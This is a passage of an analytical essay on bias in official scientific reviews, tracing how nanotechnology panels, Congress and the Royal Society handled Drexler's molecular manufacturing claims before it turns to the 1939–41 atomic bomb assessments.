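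These positions are compatible, since basic knowledge can take years to become a weapon or a product. The panel may also have been right that open publication leaked little. Still, it stressed how far research was from weapons when scientists might be blamed, and how closely research was tied to technology when they might receive funding. Either passage alone would have misled a reader, though neither contained a false statement.

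Gieryn used these cases to identify three situations in which boundary-work is likely. Members of a profession may want to expand into territory that others hold, as Tyndall did. They may want to monopolise authority and resources by calling rivals pseudo-scientists or amateurs, as the anatomists did. Or they may want to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for the consequences of their work, as the 1982 panel did. Gieryn added that nobody could accuse any of them of "bad faith". Respectability bias can also occur without bad faith, because honest reviewers can select the true statements that protect them.

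### Boundary-work inside official advice

Gieryn mostly studied what scientists say in public, while Sheila Jasanoff studied what happens when governments ask them for advice. Her 1987 article *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* concerned disputes over chemicals that might cause cancer. If rats on very high doses develop tumours, an agency has to decide what this implies for people exposed to very low doses, and the data alone rarely determine the answer. Scientists make that choice if everyone calls it scientific, and officials make it if everyone calls it a matter of policy, so the parties to these disputes fought over the label as well as the evidence.

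In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff examined scientific advisory committees at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She distinguished ordinary research from regulatory science, which is done to support a decision, often to a deadline and without settled standards of proof. The committees she studied regularly mixed scientific judgment with policy. She thought they did best when they could negotiate the boundary between the two with the agency, and she proposed that they aim for "serviceable truth", meaning knowledge that meets scientific standards and can support a reasoned decision without waiting for certainty. Reviewers of a speculative technology also have to choose how much evidence to require, usually with less data. A reviewer who writes that a claim is "not yet ready for scientific evaluation" is partly deciding who should deal with it.

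Stephen Hilgartner's *Science on Stage* (2000) examined the Academy's 1980s advice on diet and health, treating its reports as public performances. A committee speaks with one voice in public and keeps its drafts, quarrels and compromises private. Opponents often attack a report by exposing what was kept private. When a 1980 report found no reason for healthy Americans to cut down on cholesterol, critics publicised some members' ties to the food industry. In 1985 the Academy withheld a new edition of its recommended vitamin and mineral intakes after the committee and its reviewers failed to agree. It is unusual for this much to come out, and readers usually cannot tell whether a committee agreed or wore down its dissenters.

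David Guston was more optimistic. In *Between Politics and Science* (2000) and related articles, he described *boundary organisations*, which stand between science and politics, include people from both, answer to both, and produce things that both can use. His examples included federal offices that investigate research misconduct or help turn publicly funded discoveries into products. Answering to both sides may make it harder for an organisation to favour either. But the inventor or campaigner whose claim is under review often belongs to neither group, so an academy could satisfy both its scientists and its sponsor and still treat that person unfairly.

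### Nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005

The fullest study of boundary-work in nanotechnology is *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (2011), by the Finnish management scholars Granqvist and Laurila. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and members of Drexler's circle, whom they call futurists. They also analysed 52 issues of the Foresight Institute's newsletter, 262 items from the journal *Science*, 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. For each text, they recorded who was speaking and what that person meant by nanotechnology.

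Their evidence is weakest for the early years. The items from *Science* begin in late 1991 and the hearings in 1992, so their account of the 1980s comes mainly from the futurists' own newsletter, a few news stories and recollections from twenty years later. People also tend to remember a dispute as more clear-cut than it was once it has ended.

In the first phase, from 1986 to the early 1990s, few people other than the futurists used the word "nanotechnology". Drexler gave dozens of lectures and taught a course at Stanford. He also presented a half-forgotten 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman as the origin of the idea, which associated it with a famous scientist. The speech was too vague for anyone to use it to prove Drexler wrong. Most scientists ignored him, and the few who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction. An early magazine debate between the journalist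 Simson Garfinkel and Drexler (Garfinkel and Drexler) was introduced with the complaint that nobody had publicly asked whether the technology would work.

Congress was more welcoming. Its Office of Technology Assessment invited Drexler to a workshop on miniaturisation in 1990, and he testified at a hearing on clean technologies in 1992. Meanwhile, scientists began to use the word "nanotechnology" differently. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. This definition covered much of existing physics and chemistry and did not require assemblers.

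During the second phase, which lasted until 1999, scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and some of the excitement around it. Smalley started a nanotechnology programme at Rice and spoke at two Foresight conferences. At a congressional hearing in 1999 he promised a "golden new era" that would revolutionise industry and people's lives. One physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers who wanted a major funding programme had done a lot of "hyping way beyond Drexler". A lobbyist explained that funding was growing fast for biomedical research but stagnating for physics, chemistry and engineering, and that nanotechnology was a way to get Congress excited about those fields.

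President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, in a speech that recalled Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. A writer in The New Atlantis who sided with Drexler claimed in 2004 that lawmakers had thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. The legislators probably had mixed motives, but Clinton's wording shows that the futurist promise was still useful in 2000.

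Talk of nanotechnology's dangers soon became inconvenient for researchers. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity. In November *Science* quoted the Stanford biophysicist Steven Block, who wanted researchers to dissociate themselves from the "lunatic fringe". Michael Crichton's bestselling novel *Prey*, about an escaped swarm of tiny machines, came out in 2002, and Prince Charles expressed concern about grey goo in 2003. Scientists had recently watched a public backlash against genetically modified food in Europe. They also had much more to lose, because public funding for nanotechnology in both the United States and the European Union grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005.

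In this third phase, scientists tried, with some success, to move the discussion of risk from self-copying machines to the toxicity of very small particles. Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's other founder, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified at a hearing on social implications in April 2003, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. But no futurists took part in a government workshop on the same subject in December, or in the later hearings that Granqvist and Laurila studied. The Foresight Institute then played down self-replication, emphasised benefits and relaunched itself in 2005.

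This looks much like Gieryn's second and third occasions. Scientists used the promise while raising money, then distanced themselves from the people who had made it once the accompanying dangers threatened that money. But scientists may also have doubted assemblers all along and seen no need to say so until the idea became famous. The dates partly support this second explanation. Scientific American ran a critical story years before the Initiative existed, and Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* called it "biased". Granqvist and Laurila also cite Smalley's written testimony from 1999, before Joy's article, as an example of scientists attacking the futurist version. *Prey* came out too late to explain either Block's remark or Smalley's 2001 article on assemblers.

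The public threat may also have been smaller than scientists feared, though they could still have acted on an exaggerated fear. The 2010 review *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* reports that news coverage of nanotechnology was relatively rare and mostly about progress, and found no evidence that the news media were driving the debate. The best evidence of a double standard is that scientists went on calling nanotechnology revolutionary after rejecting the futurists' revolution as unscientific.

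### Two readings of the Drexler–Smalley letters

The letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* appeared near the end of this struggle. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine helped shape the dispute as well as publishing it. They introduce the term "para-scientific media" for publications that are closely tied to formal scientific publishing but also try to reach other kinds of experts. On their account, people at such publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn complicated uncertainties into two opposed views. The resulting controversy attracted an audience and influenced policy and research agendas.

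The magazine's introduction fits this description quite well. Baum wrote that the two men would "square off" over whether devices that position atoms and molecules "in almost any environment" are physically possible. This yes-or-no question about an ambitious machine leaves out the view that a modest version might work with a few materials in a vacuum. It also leaves out the question on which the two men really disagreed, which was how many reactions an arm could control.

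However, the magazine did not start the quarrel. Drexler had already posted his first letter on the Foresight Institute's website, where he began by accusing Smalley of publicly misrepresenting his work. He called Smalley's argument a straw man and compared a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament. In his last letter, Smalley placed Drexler in a "pretend world", told him that he and the people around him had "scared our children", and asked other chemists to help reassure the children. An editor probably could not have made either man sound moderate. Smalley's appeal to other chemists is a clear case of boundary-work, since he was asking a profession to unite against Drexler.

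Drexler's supporters did boundary-work as well. In the newsletters that Granqvist and Laurila read, Peterson described others who used the word nanotechnology as "wannabes looking for funding", and the Foresight community urged members to use different terms with researchers and politicians and to report how well they worked. In *Smalley/Drexler debate MNT in C&E News cover story*, the Foresight Institute announced that Smalley had failed to defend national policy. Elsewhere, it attributed his objections to fear for government funding. This had some basis, since Baum also reported that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support. But his argument about controlling many atoms at once would be just as weak if he had had no funding to protect.

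Seven years before Kaplan and Radin, Bueno (2004) gave a different explanation in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. Bueno, a philosopher, thinks the two men talked past each other because they lacked shared standards. They used different theories, since Drexler reasoned from mechanics and Smalley from chemistry. They also had different concepts of an assembler, which Drexler saw as a small factory and Smalley as something like an enzyme. Finally, their methods differed. Drexler wanted to show on paper that a device breaks no physical law and leave its construction for later, while Smalley would not accept that the device was possible until he knew what someone could do and control in a laboratory.

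If Bueno is right, the two men could have disagreed without either having a bad motive, because a chemist and an engineer could honestly read the same book and differ about whether it had proved anything. An official review committee of chemists might therefore reject a proposal by standards its author never tried to meet, while every member believed the decision was fair.

Bueno probably exaggerates the gap, though. Drexler's second letter appealed to transition-state theory, a standard part of chemistry. In *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, the historian Bensaude-Vincent (2004) also observes that Drexler and his opponents took inspiration from living systems and described them as machines. With this much in common, they could have argued about whether a particular reaction would work.

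Bueno does find common ground between the two men, who agreed that building an assembler would require suitable microscopes and other tools to control matter at that scale. From this, Bueno concludes that Smalley was justified in demanding detectable results and that Smalley's overall approach seems more adequate. That doesn't follow, because an engineer can calculate whether a bridge would stand before having the crane needed to build it. Smalley's demand makes much more sense as a test of whether anyone can build an assembler with foreseeable tools than as a test of whether the laws of nature allow one.

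### Signs to look for in a review

Committees deliberate in private, so readers usually have to judge them by what they publish. These studies suggest five signs of respectability bias that readers can check for without knowing anyone's motives.

Panels can avoid an awkward claim by answering a narrower question. Once the US programme had defined nanotechnology as work between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, a reviewer could assess the entire field without mentioning assemblers. Readers can check for this by comparing the statement of task with the proponents' own description of their claim. There can be good reasons for narrowing, since the sponsor may have written the question and attention is limited. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) recounts the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that speculative ethics wastes effort that could go to developments already under way. Narrowing is more worrying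 if the panel then draws a conclusion about the broad question.

Combe complained of one-sided membership, and the government workshop of December 2003 is a later example. A reader can look up what members said about the claim before they joined. The main question is whether the organisers left out people who had the necessary skills and took the claim seriously. Jones, who knew the physics and rejected some arguments from both camps, would have been an obvious candidate for a review of molecular manufacturing. Adding believers does not always help, since filling half a panel with phrenologists would not have improved its knowledge of anatomy.

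Another sign is a demand for a demonstration that the claim's proponents say is not yet possible. Neither Drexler nor Smalley expected anyone to have an assembler in 2003, so the lack of one was not evidence for either of them. A fair reviewer would ask for something that ought to be possible already if the claim is right, such as a calculation for another reaction or an experiment with a microscope tip. The reviewer should apply the same standard to colleagues' claims, since nobody could demonstrate the golden era that Smalley promised Congress either.

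The tone of a review can be harsher than its findings. Smalley raised a serious doubt about how many reactions would work reliably, but that was a much weaker claim than his promise to children that there would be "no such monster". Readers of an official report can check for this by comparing the adjectives in the summary with the analysis in the body. They should hold advocates to the same standard. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but few scientists had examined it in detail.

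Finally, labels such as "science fiction", "pseudo-science" or "lunatic fringe" may take the place of arguments. One way to check is to remove the label and see what is left. Hamilton insulted phrenology, but he also offered measurements, which remain when the insults are removed. Without "lunatic fringe", Block's remark contains only the advice to keep away, although a short quotation in a magazine may omit reasons that he gave elsewhere. Reviewers can also choose their criteria to suit the label. *Beyond regulatory compression* (2016) lists conflict with current theory, results that others cannot replicate, and financial or political motives as the usual grounds for disputing someone's credibility. Drexler's ideas were largely consistent with current theory, but he had no results for others to replicate, so friends and critics could each pick the criterion they preferred.

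All five signs have counterparts in a review that is too favourable. For example, the reviewers may all be enthusiasts, their summary may be more optimistic than their analysis, and they may call critics "Luddites" instead of answering them.

Each sign alone is only weak evidence of bias. Suppose a reader puts the chance that a panel was biased at 30%, and a certain sign appears in 80% of biased reviews and 40% of unbiased ones. Finding that sign raises the chance to 46%, and finding five independent signs of that strength would raise it to 93%. But the signs are not independent. One irritable panel chair could be responsible for the tone, the labels and the guest list, and five signs with a common cause may be little better evidence than one.

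We also don't know how often these signs of boundary-work occur. *Legitimacy as Social Infrastructure*, a 2025 review, found that nearly all the articles it examined from science and technology studies concerned practices at the edge of scientific validity or public acceptance. Scholars who mainly study controversies will see plenty of boundary-work but have few uneventful reviews for comparison. To learn how often unbiased panels produce the same signs, researchers would have to look for them in a sample of ordinary reports.

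A biased review also doesn't show that the claim was right. If a panel would have rejected a claim whether or not it was true, its rejection is uninformative, and a reader should go back to what the technical evidence supported beforehand. The Edinburgh anatomists would show at least three of the five signs, but a reader who threw out their verdict for that reason would still have to explain Hamilton's measurements.

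## What official reviews of molecular manufacturing said

### The 1991 miniaturisation study

Official reviewers first considered molecular manufacturing as a small part of *Miniaturization Technologies*, a 1991 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of how electronic and mechanical devices were shrinking. The workshop to which OTA had invited Drexler took place on 19 February of that year. Karl Hess, a professor of electrical engineering, chaired it. The participants included a physicist from the National Security Agency, a researcher from IBM and the director of the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell. Two of the fifteen people invited represented the molecular approach.

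The index, a rough guide to how much space each subject received, lists two pages for molecular machines and ten for micromechanics, the making of machines a few thousandths of a millimetre across. In the foreword, the agency's director, John Gibbons, wrote mainly about how American companies could turn laboratory successes into sales.

Two seats in fifteen seems fair, or even generous, because in 1991 micromotors existed, assemblers did not, and few scientists had heard of Drexler's idea. A suspicious reader could still point to the small number of seats and the workshop's narrow subject, but nobody there had a large nanotechnology budget to protect by keeping Drexler away, since the workshop took place nine years before the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

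### How Congress changed its question

In 2003 Congress came close to ordering a full study of molecular manufacturing. On 1 May, three weeks after Peterson and Kurzweil testified about long-term dangers, the House Committee on Science met to amend a nanotechnology bill. The committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that David Wu of Oregon proposed a feasibility study and Brad Sherman of California proposed a safety study. The committee adopted both proposals by voice vote.

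The House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, as amended, would have given the National Academy of Sciences three years to examine the state of the technology, identify the main barriers and review the relevant research. The Academy would then have tried to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy would have had to estimate when commercial production might be possible and recommend a research agenda. The House Committee on Science thought a separate Academy panel might be the best way to conduct the study. The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19.

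The Senate's version had no such study. In September, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), from the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, mentioned public fears of grey goo, but the outside review it described would mostly have covered the programme's technical successes, management and funding. Negotiators from the two chambers then spent two months on a compromise, according to the House debate in *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Congressional Record, 2003).

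The House wanted to know the technical feasibility of "the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". Section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* added "molecular self-assembly for" before those words and dropped the House's detailed instructions. The Act also removed the distribution of "molecular manufacturing" from the seven subjects the House had listed for the safety study. It kept the other six with small changes, including self-replicating machines. Congress therefore asked for advice on guidelines for self-replicating machines without asking whether anyone could build them. Paul Holister, a nanotechnology consultant, called this absurd in a comment reproduced in Rawstern's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

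The change was easy to miss. Semiconductor Digest's *Senate approves nanotech bill; next stops* quoted Tim Kyger, the Foresight Institute's Washington representative, who was pleased that the bill included a feasibility study on molecular manufacturing. The journalist Howard Lovy repeated Kyger's remark in a post, *Senate passes compromise nano bill* (2003), that also included the clause about self-assembly. A week later, Lovy retracted his view that Drexler's supporters had reason to celebrate.

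By then a trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance, had welcomed the new wording, pointing out in its newsletter that the bill no longer contained an "elaborate feasibility study" of Drexler's proposal. Its vice president, Nathan Tinker, told Lovy that the Alliance's leaders had complained about the House's study to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate committee. The leaders had argued that the government should concentrate on technologies likely to find a market within about 15 years.

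The Alliance's head, Mark Modzelewski, defended the outcome in an interview that the Foresight Institute reposted as *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. He said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He later ridiculed the "elaborate fantasy" that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. The New Atlantis pointed out that his colleague had already described the approach to McCain's staff.

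The bills' texts prove that the question changed, and the newsletter shows that the Alliance understood what the new wording left out. The evidence that the Alliance lobbied for the change is Tinker's account, which is fairly good evidence, although lobbyists sometimes exaggerate their influence. It is only an inference that McCain's staff acted because of the Alliance. Since the Senate committee's bill had never included the study, the negotiators may have settled on a small one as a compromise. Holister first thought that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers, but he dropped this explanation after hearing from people involved. No speaker in the House debate explained the change, and one, Michael Burgess of Texas, still spoke of moving into "an age of self-replication".

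The Alliance's argument about markets was reasonable for deciding which research to fund, but weak as an objection to a study. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all the outside advice and studies in the House bill would cost about $700,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the $849 million requested for nanotechnology in 2004. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who sided with Drexler, suggested a better argument for the Alliance, which was that people who had got used to stain-resistant trousers and simple medical devices might react more calmly to advanced nanotechnology later. But he doubted that avoiding the debate would work.

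Congress had therefore narrowed the question before the Academy chose any reviewers. The narrower question made it easier for them to avoid molecular manufacturing, but it is not evidence that they wanted to.

### The British inquiry of 2004

In June 2003 Britain's government commissioned a broader review from the Royal Society (the national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The government asked them to cover the whole field of nanotechnology, including its possible future uses, and to estimate, where possible, when the most far-reaching applications might arrive. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, which included physicists who worked with scanning probe microscopes, an expert on lung disease, the philosopher Onora O'Neill and the environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt. The group took written and oral evidence, held workshops and commissioned a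 survey of about 1,000 people, of whom 29% had heard of nanotechnology.

The two academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They listed "positional assembly", the placing of atoms or molecules one by one, among the ways to build things from the bottom up, but judged it too laborious for industry, as it certainly was with the microscope tips available at the time. They discussed self-replicating machines and grey goo only in a short annex, where they concluded that regulators had more pressing concerns.

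The academies argued that nobody had any idea how to make a mechanical device that could copy itself without help, even at an ordinary size. This was a good reason not to expect grey goo soon, but it left open whether the laws of nature allow such a device.

They also wrote that they had found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. The point about journals is defensible if it applies only to complete replicators. Walch and Merkle had published their calculation of a carbon-placing reaction in a scientific journal, but it covered only one tool and one reaction. The lack of mainstream interest is weaker evidence, because scientists may ignore an idea either because it is bad or because they do not want colleagues to associate them with it.

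The academies cited a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix as a retraction of the grey goo warning. By then Drexler was more worried about powerful weapons that did not replicate, so the annex addressed his 1986 warning much better than his 2004 one. To assess molecular manufacturing, the academies would have had to ask what a factory without self-copying machines could make and who might control it.

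The academies gave priority to manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that could get loose and enter the body. Companies already sold sunscreens containing very small particles. A substance can be more reactive in small particles than in larger pieces because more of its atoms are at the surface. Research on air pollution and asbestos had shown that inhaled particles and fibres could cause disease, but regulators often treated a chemical as the same substance whatever its particle size. The academies recommended that factories and laboratories treat nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous, and that nobody release free nanoparticles to clean up pollution until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They also asked for a research centre costing £5–6 million a year for ten years.

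The academies recommended precautions against nanoparticles before anyone had shown that most of them were harmful, yet wanted published evidence before taking replicators seriously. I would not put much weight on this apparent double standard, because the two cases called for different actions. Workers could already inhale nanoparticles, and ordinary measures could reduce their exposure. Regulators had no replicators to restrict, and could at most have supported research and watched for progress. The academies did advise the government to set up a group to look for problems with new technologies early.

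Respectability bias is easier to suspect in the annex's reliance on mainstream opinion and in its treatment of Drexler's change of mind. None of the working group's members was a prominent supporter of molecular manufacturing. An innocent explanation is that the group had a huge subject to cover, and most people who worried about Drexler's idea in 2003 were worried about grey goo. Granqvist and Laurila found that attention to toxic particles suited scientists who wanted to move the discussion away from self-copying machines. But the recommendations were inconvenient for the researchers and companies that had to handle the particles, so protecting nanotechnology is unlikely to have been the group's only aim.

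### What the American committee wrote in 2006

*A Matter of Size* first addressed the question Congress had left to the National Research Council, which was whether self-assembly could be used to make materials and devices. The council's committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and considered materials and devices separately. It classed a lump of brass as a material and a brass door lock as a device, because the lock's parts have different functions. The committee answered yes for both, since industry already made membranes and simple medical sensors by self-assembly.

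It then explained that this answer was not enough because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so making very complex things from molecules would require a more sophisticated process. The committee called assessing such processes its "important task", although the law had not asked for this.

The result covers much of what the House had wanted to know before the negotiators shortened the question.

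| Subject in the House bill | The committee's answer in 2006 |
|---|---|
| State of the technology | Microscope tips could control a few reactions, and engineers had added a chemical switch to a protein motor |
| Main barriers | The necessary tools did not exist, and nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas |
| Relevant research | A survey of chip-making and of engineering with biological molecules |
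| Feasibility | The arguments used accepted science, but nobody could reliably predict how well the systems would perform |
| Date | None |
| Research agenda | General advice on experiments, without a programme or a budget |

The committee was quite optimistic about some of the science. It wrote that many scientists foresaw a distant future in which people could build "nearly any stable chemical structure" atom by atom or molecule by molecule. This is close to Drexler's much-criticized 1986 claim about "virtually any stable pattern". The committee considered that prospect very different from the popular image of factories that make computers or buildings very cheaply. Such factories would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. Drexler had argued that they could achieve all this, but the committee did not say whether it found his figures convincing.

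The review placed Drexler's work outside both conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It said the work might belong with "visionary engineering analysis" such as Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets. This can be read as praise, because Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right about space travel, but the same sentence also mentions studies of space elevators, cables that would carry loads into orbit, and nobody has built one. A legislator could learn from the comparison what kind of argument Drexler had made, but very little about how likely it was to succeed.

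The committee's main conclusion was that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of these systems, or the best research path towards the most capable ones. This was correct in 2006, when experimenters had tried very few of the reactions involved. It also counts against Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible as much as against Drexler's claims about what they could do, because both depended on predicting how the systems would perform.

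Still, the committee could have explained its uncertainty more fully. Its report presents the design as unproven but doesn't identify which part is most likely to fail. The committee did not examine any proposed reaction in detail, or the disputes over surfaces and friction. It reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could do, but cited no survey. Its notes refer repeatedly to *Nanosystems* and never to Smalley or Jones.

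The committee gave no date for molecular manufacturing, but it was more willing to extrapolate about chip-making, another route to atomic precision. The newest factories in 2006 could make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if engineers kept halving the smallest dimension every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years. Eight halvings would reduce 90 nanometres to about 0.35 nanometres, roughly the spacing of atoms on a silicon surface. The committee warned that unpredictable factors could change the outcome and that silicon transistors would stop working before then.

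I think the committee had good reasons to treat the two fields differently, though it might have been applying a double standard in favour of a respectable industry. Chip-makers had decades of measured progress to extrapolate from, whereas molecular manufacturing had no comparable series of results. The committee was also describing the size of a pattern that a machine could draw, which is much easier to forecast than the performance of an entire factory.

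The committee asked for basic experiments on critical steps and for "proof-of-principle" studies with immediate value. It did not demand that Drexler's supporters produce a working assembler, which would have been unfair. It advised funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision".

The evidence on membership is mixed. The committee included Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, who was not hostile to ambitious technology. The National Research Council's acknowledgements list twelve outside reviewers, including the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who had argued against assemblers in Scientific American in 2001. None of the twelve was a prominent supporter of molecular manufacturing. Mark Welland, a member of the British working group, advised the American committee as a consultant, so the two reviews were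 not fully independent.

The chapter's conclusions also leave out the most favourable statement in its analysis, that the technical arguments make use of accepted scientific knowledge. An official who read only the conclusions would learn that theoretical calculations were possible but that nobody could predict the results with confidence. This is accurate, but it gives a poorer impression of the proposal than the whole chapter does. The omission may result from shortening a long discussion.

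The review shows a stronger sign of bias in how it handled another question from Congress, about guidelines for the responsible development of nanotechnology. The National Research Council's statement of task listed self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. But the committee wrote in the preface that assessing the more futuristic subjects, such as artificial intelligence and "similar topics popularized in science fiction", would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks", and concentrated on the environment, health and safety.

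The committee thus exceeded its task by discussing whether molecular manufacturing would work, and fell short of it on long-term dangers. It had a sensible practical reason for not assessing those dangers, since it had decided to cover only subjects on which some reliable data existed, and nobody can write detailed safety standards for a machine without a design. But that shows only that standards would have been premature. By contrasting "real" with "perceived" risks, the committee implied that the dangers it had not assessed were imaginary. It could have written that it had no basis for an estimate, and named the developments that should prompt another review.

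Overall, the 2006 chapter is a poor example of a false dismissal, because the committee took up a question that Congress had dropped, described the proposal fairly and recommended experiments. The preface is a better example of respectability bias, since it uses "science fiction" in place of an argument. But a few sentences in a preface are not enough to show whether the members wanted to protect their reputations or just to finish a very large review.

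### How the two sides read the 2006 chapter

Drexler regarded the chapter as support. He said the committee had found that his analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, that it considered calculation insufficient, and that it believed research in this direction deserved support. Adam Keiper quoted this summary in a later post for The New Atlantis and thought it fair.

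Drexler's summary is fair about the science and the experiments, but generous in other respects. The committee wrote that arguments for high speed and low error rates "have been provided", which is weaker than saying that those arguments dealt with the main difficulties. The summary also leaves out that the committee thought scaling up would be "a daunting task" and saw no research plan in the existing work. The committee's advice on funding favoured people who could produce experimental results, so supporters who worked mainly on designs and simulations might have received nothing.

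The committee declined to predict how molecular manufacturing would perform, but it did not reject the idea. If it had considered the technology impossible, it would have had no reason to suggest ways "to bring this field forward". A sceptic could still quote the same chapter against molecular manufacturing, since the proposal was outside the mainstream and the tools did not exist, but reading the chapter as a rejection would be a worse mistake than Drexler's.

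Jones called Keiper's account of the history surrounding the review "hugely misleading at almost every point". He thought it would lead readers to believe that Drexler had popularised a plan of Feynman's, that the government had launched its programme to carry out that plan, and that chemists had then diverted the money. Jones argued that Feynman had offered only a loose set of ideas, that Drexler had been more original than the story allows, and that much of the world's nanotechnology research took place in countries where the American quarrel did not matter. He was right that Congress's decisions cannot explain the pace of research everywhere. If assemblers were close, a Japanese or Chinese group could have built one regardless of what Smalley told the chemists.

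### What happened to the advice

The committee's advice came with no budget, and no agency was responsible for carrying it out. Around 2009, Keiper wrote that no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. The government's nanotechnology programme indeed never set up a line of research to test Drexler's designs.

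But the claim was too sweeping. Jones replied that many researchers had studied reactions controlled by microscope tips, and assumed that the federal programme had paid for some of that work. In 2008 the Texas company Zyvex announced nearly $10 million from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and a state fund to develop atomically precise manufacturing on silicon. James Von Ehr had founded Zyvex to build assemblers and had testified to the Senate committee in 2003. So at least one company from Drexler's side of the dispute could get federal money if it proposed an experiment with a nearer goal.

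Supporters also tried to supply the missing research plan. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a research organisation that helps run several American national laboratories, published a roadmap for "productive nanosystems". It focused much more on proteins, DNA and other practical starting points than the popular picture of diamond factories had.

Britain's main public funder of physical science and engineering went further and funded research. In January 2007 it brought researchers together for a week, with Jones in charge, to invent projects on the "software control of matter". They had to look for ways to arrange atoms or molecules according to a blueprint the user could choose. The funder supported three projects. The following year it gave Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years for his experiments with microscope tips, including tests of reactions that Freitas and other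 supporters of molecular manufacturing had calculated. Jones and Moriarty, two of the best-informed critics of molecular manufacturing, therefore did more to get parts of it tested than most official reviewers had.

Nothing suggests that the American committee's advice caused this. Jones had been recommending small, testable projects for years, and British scientists had their own reasons to be interested. The British government had also been slow to act on a more conventional warning. In its 2005 response to the two academies, it accepted much of their advice on nanoparticles but did not create the research centre they wanted. Governments often fail to fund recommendations that nobody ridicules, so neglect of a recommendation is not good evidence that officials thought its subject disreputable.

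The US Department of Energy eventually took up the subject under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". Its manufacturing office held a workshop in 2015 and later funded several projects, reasoning that exact control of structure could save energy, for example in membranes whose pores let through only the intended molecules. Zyvex and its partners received money to make electronic devices by removing chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, the technique that Lyding's group had introduced and the 2006 committee had described.

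These programmes were much smaller than the effort Drexler's supporters wanted, and they mostly tested tools and components. Their results can show whether a particular reaction or building method works, but not yet how well a complete factory would perform, which the 2006 committee had declined to predict.

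## Other official reviews of speculative claims, and how they turned out

Nobody has built a molecular factory, so we can't tell whether the 2006 nanotechnology committee was too cautious, and one unsettled case cannot show a general bias. Later events have provided better tests of other reviews. Physicists judged the atomic bomb feasible before anyone had separated enough uranium to make one, concluded that beam weapons for shooting down missiles were far out of reach, and rejected cold fusion. They also had to decide whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. Biologists are now considering a similar question about mirror-image bacteria.

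### The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1941

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about this, and Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* names three members: Lyman Briggs, who directed the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. The first grant for experiments was $6,000.

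In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated how much uranium a bomb would need. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium, so a small lump loses too many to keep the chain reaction going. Above a certain size, the *critical mass*, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last and the lump explodes. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful kind. They calculated a critical mass of 600 grams for a ball of pure uranium-235.

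Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low, because they assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 about eight times more readily than they do. The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. But the error did not affect their main conclusion, that an aeroplane could carry the bomb.

The British government set up a committee of physicists, codenamed MAUD, to investigate. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that July that its members had "entered the project with more skepticism than belief" but had come to think that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to make three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and thought there could be enough uranium-235 for one bomb before 1944. They admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does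 nothing. But they argued that their estimate of the critical mass, though uncertain, was very unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter.

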